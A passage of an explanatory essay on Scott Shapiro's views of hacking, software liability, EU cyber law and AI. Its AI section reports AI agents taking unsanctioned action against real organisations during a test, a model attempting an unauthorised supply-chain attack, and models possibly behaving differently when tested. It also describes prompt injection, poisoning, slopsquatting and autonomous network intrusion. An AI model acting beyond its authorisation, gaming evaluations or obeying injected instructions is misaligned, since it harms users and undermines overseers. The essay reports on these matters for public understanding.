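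These botnets don't prove that the law failed at its narrower task. Their operators relied heavily on unpatched flaws in the devices' software, and a unique password doesn't help if an attacker can bypass the login. Other devices, such as the cheap television boxes the FBI warned about in 2025, come with malicious software already installed. Many devices also predate the law. The law has probably made default passwords rarer on new products, which is useful, but Shapiro's statement is wrong if "the problem" means botnets of household devices.

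The law also differs considerably from the liability Shapiro wants. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law* notes that the law gives victims no right to sue and sets no specific penalties, leaving enforcement to public officials such as the state's Attorney General. Any effect it had came from one clear technical rule that companies could follow cheaply. A general duty to write software carefully would be much harder to follow.

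### The case against software liability

A court would have to decide how secure is secure enough, since nobody in this debate expects perfect software. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024) explain in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* that a simple duty to act "reasonably" can adapt to anything from a phone game to a hospital system, but developers can't easily tell in advance what a court will demand. Some companies will waste money on excessive precautions, while others will take too few and hope to avoid liability. There is also little good data on which practices improve code and by how much.

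A large company can pay for lawyers and audits more easily than a start-up can. Bambauer and Teplinsky warn that large companies might lobby for expensive rules to keep smaller competitors out. Volunteers who write open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free, are even more vulnerable because they have no sales revenue to cover damages. The 2023 strategy placed responsibility on the company that builds a free component into a commercial product, rather than on the component's author. This seems right, since the company makes money from the component and can test it first.

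Another objection is that the criminal, not the software maker, caused the harm. The security expert Bruce Schneier answers that several parties can share the blame. *On Software Liabilities* (Schneier, 2024) repeats his 2003 argument that the software company, the attacker and the network's owner should each bear part of the cost, which now falls entirely on the owner. Courts already divide responsibility like this after car accidents and restaurant poisonings.

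Musser raises a harder version of the objection. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost about as much as NotPetya. The small Ukrainian company whose accounting software spread NotPetya could probably have done little to stop the Russian hackers, whereas CrowdStrike apparently rushed out its update without adequate testing. Yet most liability proposals cover only flaws that an attacker exploits, so they could hold the Ukrainian company liable but not CrowdStrike.

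Musser would instead treat software development more like medicine or law, where professionals owe a duty of care to their clients. Developers could be liable for ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, but only to people with whom they have a contract or something close to one. This limits the risk of ruinous claims but works badly for Mirai. The owners of the hijacked cameras lost little. Most of the harm fell on Dyn and the websites that relied on it, which could not sue under Musser's limit because they had no contract with the camera makers. The manufacturers would therefore have had little more reason to change the cameras' passwords.

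### Dempsey's floor and safe harbour

Jim Dempsey, who teaches law at Berkeley, has worked out the most detailed answer to these objections. In a 2024 paper for Lawfare, Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability*, argues that every legal theory leads to the same question, "How buggy is too buggy?" He doesn't want to leave it to juries case by case, because they give no reasons for their verdicts and car safety took decades to develop that way. His proposal sorts flaws into three groups:

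1. **Known mistakes.** A government agency would publish a list of flaws that no product should have. If an attacker used one of them to cause harm, the maker would be liable almost automatically.
2. **Other flaws that the maker should have avoided.** As in a lawsuit over a badly designed car, the victim would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed at little extra cost.
3. **Flaws that are hard to find.** A maker that had followed demanding development practices would be safe from liability. One such practice is fuzz testing, which means feeding a program random input to see whether it breaks.

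Default passwords and buffer overflows belong on the first list. A buffer overflow happens when a program accepts more input than it has room for and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. An attacker can write the excess so that the computer runs it as instructions, an example of what Shapiro calls duality. Programmers have known how to prevent buffer overflows for decades. Dempsey would compile the list by starting from a catalogue of 934 common weaknesses kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the government.

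Dempsey has a good reason for not letting a good development process excuse every flaw. The best-known American guidelines for secure development, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, let a company define its own risks and choose its own precautions. A company could follow them fully and still ship a camera with the password "admin", but under Dempsey's proposal it would be liable for that flaw anyway.

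The list would be harder to write than he suggests. Jeff Williams, who helped create a well-known ranking of web security flaws, called the idea unworkable. According to Resilient Cyber's *Software*, he objected that every type of flaw ranges from obvious cases to "insanely complex" ones. A default password is easy to spot, but a buffer overflow may depend on a rare interaction between two parts of a huge program. The list should probably be short and describe specific mistakes instead of whole categories. But a shorter list would leave more cases in the second group, which Dempsey concedes courts would still have to decide one by one.

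Dempsey's proposal does less to settle who can sue. He mainly has in mind businesses suing their suppliers, so Dyn's position would remain uncertain unless Congress also let non-customers sue. Software liability would remedy some of the failures in Shapiro's book, especially the password failure behind Mirai, but it would have done little about the phone call to T-Mobile or the phishing email to Podesta.

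### Where the law stands in December 2026

Congress never passed the legislation that the Biden administration requested, and the Trump administration has dropped the idea. The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, contains only a promise to "address liability", which could just as easily mean protecting companies from lawsuits, since it appears in a sentence about reducing the burden of regulation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) finds no discussion of new liabilities in the strategy. It adds that the administration had already reversed a Biden plan for stricter security requirements on companies that sell software to the government.

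The European Union has gone much further by passing two laws. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates how companies make and maintain connected products and software. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation when a defective product harms them.

| Date | What changes in the EU |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Cyber Resilience Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
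| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for member states to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies, including security requirements and checks for new products |

According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting duty covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. The other requirements will generally apply to older products only if someone substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027, so millions of insecure cameras can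 lawfully stay in use.

The revised directive expressly covers software, and a victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless. It also deals with two obstacles that American victims face. A company can't use its contract to exclude this liability, and it can't pay the victim less because a hacker contributed to the damage. The directive exempts open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity.

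But the directive still doesn't give Shapiro what he asked for. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that companies will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. People can also claim for damage to their property and for the destruction of personal data, but businesses can't claim at all. If ransomware destroys your family photographs, you may have a case against the maker of the flawed software. If a thief uses the same flaw to empty your bank account, you can't claim under the directive and will need some other law. So even Europe's much stricter system keeps the basic distinction behind the economic loss rule.

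### Encryption

Shapiro does not want the law to dictate every technical choice. He told 1Password's podcast that he strongly supports encryption and opposes backdoors, which are deliberate weaknesses that would let the authorities read encrypted messages. He said American law already offers many ways around encryption, and that using them would be much easier than changing how the whole world protects its information.

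He did not name these routes in the interview. Investigators can, for example, get a warrant for unencrypted copies held by a cloud company or for records of who contacted whom. With a court's permission, they can also hack a suspect's phone. These methods don't always work, since some companies now encrypt the copies too, and American courts disagree about whether the police can force suspects to reveal a passcode. But building in access is dangerous. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

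## What did Shapiro say about AI, and how has it held up?

Most of Shapiro's interviews about the book took place within a year or so of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so his hosts also asked him about AI. He told Syed that AI can be an attacker, a defender or a target.

### Attacker, defender and target

Shapiro's example of how AI could be used in an attack was the "god bot", a chatbot that supposedly tells believers what God or Jesus would say. A criminal who ran one could tell users that God wanted them to send somebody cryptocurrency. Shapiro expected god bots to become very powerful tools of manipulation, though he didn't mention a theft involving one. In popsciencebooks' *Scott Shapiro*, a written interview from August 2023, he also said that criminals could use cloned voices and generated fingerprints to fool biometric systems.

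Security teams had already been using AI for over a decade to spot intruders. Such a program learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when something unusual happens. The difficulty is false alarms. If ten connections in a million are hostile and the program wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones, and someone has to sort through them.

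Shapiro listed three ways to attack an AI system itself:

- **Adversarial machine learning** often means changing an input slightly so that the AI misreads it, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign.
- **Poisoning** means planting harmful examples in the material the AI learns from. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, worked on this with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and suggested in 2025 that it may be easier than people had believed.
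- **Prompt injection** means hiding instructions in text that the AI will read. If you ask an AI assistant to summarise your email, a stranger's message might tell it to forward your bank statements, and the assistant might obey.

Prompt injection fits Shapiro's idea of duality better than his older examples do. A language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, reads its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Developers can't yet separate the two as reliably as a shop can stop its database from treating a customer's name as a command. They can train the model to ignore suspicious instructions and can require permission before it sends anything, but these measures only reduce the risk. Shapiro's claim that every computer is hackable is therefore more convincing for language models than for ordinary programs.

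### Hallucination attacks

Shapiro was worried about programmers who ask language models for code, because the models sometimes make things up, which researchers call hallucination. Most software relies on packages, ready-made code that anyone can download from public registries, and a model may recommend a package that doesn't exist. In what Shapiro calls a hallucination attack, a criminal finds out which package names the models tend to make up, then publishes malicious software under one of them. The next programmer who follows the model's recommendation installs that software.

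Shapiro told popsciencebooks that this was "extremely dangerous" because the victims download the program willingly. The security researcher Bar Lanyado also documented the problem in 2023, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), a blog post by one of the people behind the attack's now common name, "slopsquatting".

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 code samples in two programming languages. On average, the share of recommended packages that did not exist was at least 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

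Newer models still have this problem. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same requests to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that they invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned. The one open model was no longer much worse than the rest. There were 104 names that all five models invented, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach the customers of several AI companies at once.

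But few people seem to be exploiting this weakness. Only about 1 percent of the invented names became real packages within six months, and an accidental publication of Churilov's list made no detectable difference. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malicious software, which the registries had removed, and somebody registered another with malicious software after the experiment. Shapiro identified a real and lasting weakness, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it is extremely dangerous. His advice to check a package before using it is still good, but checking that it exists isn't enough, because an attacker may have registered the invented name.

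### Is hacking still expensive?

At the book's launch event in November 2023, Shapiro said that the fear of cyberwar is inflated and that the threat of generative AI to humanity's survival is "hyperbolic", according to FSU Law. The only known record of the event is the organisers' short summary, which leaves out his reasons.

In other interviews, Shapiro gave two reasons to be calm about hacking. He said that criminals don't want to spend much effort on any one victim, and that a large country's computer systems are too varied to attack all at once. Both arguments depend on skilled attackers' time being scarce.

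An AISI test from late 2026 weakens both. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, this one had no deliberate weak path for the models to find.

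| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

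The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The security company Irregular also found limits when it tested the older GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category, Elite.

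Even so, $168 is roughly what a security consultant might charge for an hour. At that price, attempts on a thousand different networks would cost about $168,000, and each copy of the model could adapt to its target. Variety protects a country much less when attackers don't need a separate human team for every network. Many real networks have people watching them, so a lot of attempts would fail, but many small companies, schools and hospitals have nobody watching at night.

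Safeguards on OpenAI's public models may not hold attackers back for long either, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap stays the same, criminals could have a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027. AISI warns that it can't predict from this comparison whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

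Shapiro's advice to ordinary people has held up better. Spending $168 to steal one person's card number is still a bad investment, so passwords and two-factor authentication remain worthwhile. Cheap hacking also leaves part of his case against cyberwar alarm intact, because software still can't occupy territory. And defenders can run the same models on their own networks first. But his general rule that attackers won't bother with a slightly harder target depends on what an attack costs, and attacking companies has become much cheaper.

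### Is the threat to humanity "hyperbolic"?

The people who worry about extinction mostly expect it to come from future AI, not today's chatbots. They argue that companies are trying to build AI more capable than any human, and that nobody knows how to make sure such a system will pursue the goals its makers intend. A system with almost any other goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. If it were also better than humans at hacking, persuasion and science, people might be unable to stop it. In May 2023, six months before Shapiro's remark, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

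Some evidence from 2026 supports one step of this argument. According to AISI, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. The institute then investigated why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which is an attack through software that other people rely on. These incidents are very far from extinction, but capable AI systems sometimes act against their operators' wishes, and they have become much better at hacking since Shapiro spoke. "Hyperbolic" is therefore too dismissive, although nobody has shown that extinction is likely.

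### Questioning a self-driving car

Shapiro's own AI research is about what happens after an accident. He told popsciencebooks that he had joined Yale's computer scientists on a project, funded by the National Science Foundation, to make software accountable. If a self-driving car hits a child, nobody can tell what the car was trying to do just by reading its code. But investigators can ask a counterfactual question, which is how the program would have behaved if the facts had been different. For example, would the car have driven onto the sidewalk if the child had been there? If so, Shapiro says, this is evidence that the car intended to hit the child and that the cause wasn't a faulty sensor.

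A simple example with two programs shows why the question helps. One always keeps the car in the centre of its lane, and the other steers towards the child. In the accident the child was in the centre of the lane, so either program would have driven straight ahead. If the child had been on the sidewalk, three metres to the right, the first program would still have driven straight ahead, but the second would have steered right and left the road.

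A real program has far too many possible situations to try one by one. Shapiro, the Yale computer scientist Ruzica Piskac and others therefore built a tool called soid, which Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, describe. It works in three steps:

1. The tool runs the program with symbols such as *c* in place of numbers and records each path the program can take as a logical formula. Computer scientists call this symbolic execution.
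2. The investigator describes the altered facts in another formula. For example, 2 ≤ *c* ≤ 4 could cover every position on the sidewalk.
3. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can make a set of formulas true together, looks for a position on the sidewalk where the car would steer at the child. To check whether the car *always* would, the solver looks for a position where it wouldn't. If there is none, the tool has proved the answer for the whole range.

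The researchers tried this on a simulated crash. A self-driving car without the right of way entered an intersection after seeing another car signal a right turn, but the other car went straight on. Two questions distinguish three explanations:

| Explanation | Could a different turn signal have kept the car waiting? | If it had arrived first and the other car wasn't signalling, would it have waited? |
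|---|---|---|
| It drove reasonably | Yes | No |
| It was reckless | No | No |
| It was looking for a chance to crash | No | Yes, to lure the other car in front of it |

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, a second paper with Shapiro and Piskac, turned the idea into a score. Let P be the chance that the car's actual way of driving hits a pedestrian. P_max is the chance if the car drives in the way most likely to hit the pedestrian, and P_min is the chance if it drives in the way least likely to. The score is

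(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

If P is 0.8, P_max is 0.9 and P_min is 0.1, the score is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88, so the car drove almost as if it were trying to collide. If the road is so icy that P_max is 0.52 and P_min is 0.48, the car's choices could hardly change the probability of a collision, and the researchers draw no conclusion. When the result is unclear, they generate similar scenarios and score those too. Co-author Filip Cano kept this step in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025).

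### Do the answers show intention?

Judson and colleagues point out that courts can't replay a human defendant's thoughts, so they judge whether someone acted on purpose by whether the facts fit that explanation. Judson and colleagues propose treating software the same way, without claiming that a car has a mind.

This is a sensible way to distinguish some kinds of accident, but it doesn't show whose purpose was behind the car's behavior. If a programmer wanted the car to steer away from people but typed a plus sign instead of a minus, the car would follow the child onto the sidewalk, and its answers could look just like those of a car designed to kill. Judson and colleagues leave open how a court should weigh such "algorithmic intent" against evidence of what the maker wanted. Investigators would still need the company's emails, design documents and test results. The score has a related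 problem, because a car that only prioritizes speed might drive in nearly the most dangerous way possible without aiming at anyone.

Extending the method to large language models would be much harder. A model's answer depends on billions of learned numbers, and a formula describing them all would overwhelm today's solvers. Judson and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs already need far more computing than ordinary tests. The possible positions on a sidewalk are also easy to list, unlike the ways a user might ask for help. The scoring method needs a mathematical model of the car's surroundings, and in its basic form it assumes the car has no memory and always makes the same choice in the same situation. Chatbots remember the conversation and usually choose their words partly at random.

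Investigators can still change a prompt in hundreds of ways and see how a language model responds. This produces useful examples but no proof, and the model may behave differently if it detects a test.

Shapiro was more hopeful in 2023. He told popsciencebooks that he was writing a book on AI. Its premise was that twentieth-century philosophers had mostly solved the problem of understanding "black boxes", since other people's skulls are black boxes too. But we understand other people partly because we have similar bodies and needs, so we can't assume that a language model that writes like a person has a person's reasons.

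### From hacking computers to hacking law

Shapiro's later interviews are mainly about using AI to interpret law, and he has a financial interest in the subject. Foundry's *Scott J. Shapiro*, a speaker page from 2024, lists him as chief executive of Leibniz AI, a start-up that builds legal chatbots. Amazon Science lists research awards to him in 2022 and 2023 for automating legal reasoning. He was also special assistant for AI ethics to the chief AI officer of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, from 2024 to 2025, according to TalksOnLaw's *Professor Scott J. Shapiro*.

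The company's name refers to Gottfried Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher who hoped people would settle legal disputes by calculation. Shapiro gave a talk on the idea in July 2024, recorded in VCLA's *LogicLounge at CAV in Montreal*. In October 2025 he discussed AI on Connecticut radio, in The Lisa Wexler Show's *Complex AI Questions That Need Discussion*, which is available as audio with a short description. Ten days later he was the opening speaker at a library symposium. The programme, Westport Library's *AI & Us*, advertised a conversation about legal reasoning, government ethics and cybersecurity.

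His 2026 interview with Joel Cohen and the Yale law professor John Morley is more fully documented. TalksOnLaw released it as a podcast in February, *Scott Shapiro (Yale Law): Law as Code & the AI Power Shift* (2026), and as an 85-minute video in March, *Law as Code* (2026). The organisers also wrote course notes for lawyers, *Scott Shapiro Interview*, which paraphrase and expand on what he said.

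According to these notes, Shapiro compares law to an operating system for communal life and legal codes to programming languages. AI can help people both learn what the rules require and get around them. Hacking a law means using it in an unexpected way that defeats its purpose, often without breaking it.

His example is a deal by the clothing retailer J.Crew. Lenders had a claim on the company's assets, including its brand, in case it failed to repay a large loan. The loan agreement allowed J.Crew to put a limited amount of property into a foreign subsidiary. Another clause allowed that subsidiary to pass the property on to a company outside the agreement. In 2016 J.Crew used both clauses to move most of its rights in the brand, which it valued at $250 million, out of the lenders' reach. Each step had a basis in the text, but together they removed much of the protection the lenders thought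 they had.

Experienced lawyers found that route by reading closely. Shapiro expects AI to search contracts, regulations and statutes for such openings on a much larger scale. This seems right, and the comparison with software also fits the lenders' response. They began adding clauses known as "J.Crew blockers" to later loans, much as a software company issues a patch. But a loophole found by AI may still fail, because a judge can reject a clever reading, unlike a computer, which runs whatever code it receives. American tax law, for example, disregards some transactions that have no real purpose except to save tax.

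### Logic for rules, language models for cases

Shapiro distinguishes two kinds of legal work. For detailed regulations, he favours translating the rules into formal logic, as his company does with American rules on employee benefits. Suppose a health spending account pays for an expense only if it was medical (M), it fell within the plan year (D) and no insurer has already paid (not I). The rule is then "pay if M and D and not I". A program can prove the answer, show which rules it used, and ask the fewest questions, stopping, for example, if the expense was from last year.

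Shapiro thinks language models may be more useful in areas of law that depend on earlier decisions, such as parts of securities law, because they can find patterns across many cases. He warns against forcing ideas like negligence or due process into formal logic, which would make the answers look more precise than they are. He had already drawn this distinction in the abstract for his Montreal talk in CAV's *Logic Lounge*.

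The distinction is useful, and his caution about logic is more credible because he sells software based on it. But the two kinds of work overlap. The benefits rule looks mechanical, but if somebody claims for a massage, someone has to decide whether it was "medical". Someone also has to translate the regulation into logic correctly, because a proof from a mistranslated rule is still wrong. Language models, by contrast, can invent a case or misstate a real one. Shapiro wants every legal AI tool to let users open the source and check that it supports the claim.

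Even correct logic can be a problem if it runs to thousands of steps. According to TalksOnLaw, Shapiro raised the possibility in the podcast that people will no longer be able to follow a machine's legal reasoning and will have to accept its conclusions on trust. That would weaken one of the main advantages of his method, since a person whose claim is rejected learns very little from a proof that nobody can read.

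Shapiro hopes that AI will help people who can't afford a lawyer. Justin Curl and Arvind Narayanan are more doubtful in the Lawfare podcast *Why AI Won’t Revolutionize Law (At Least Not Yet)* (Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues, 2026). In the report behind the podcast, published by AI as Normal Technology, they and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI may make legal documents cheap while the results clients want stay expensive, unless the legal system changes too. Shapiro's example of online terms of service supports their argument. An AI assistant could read the whole agreement and warn you about the worst clauses, but the company still won't negotiate, so you will probably click "I agree" anyway.
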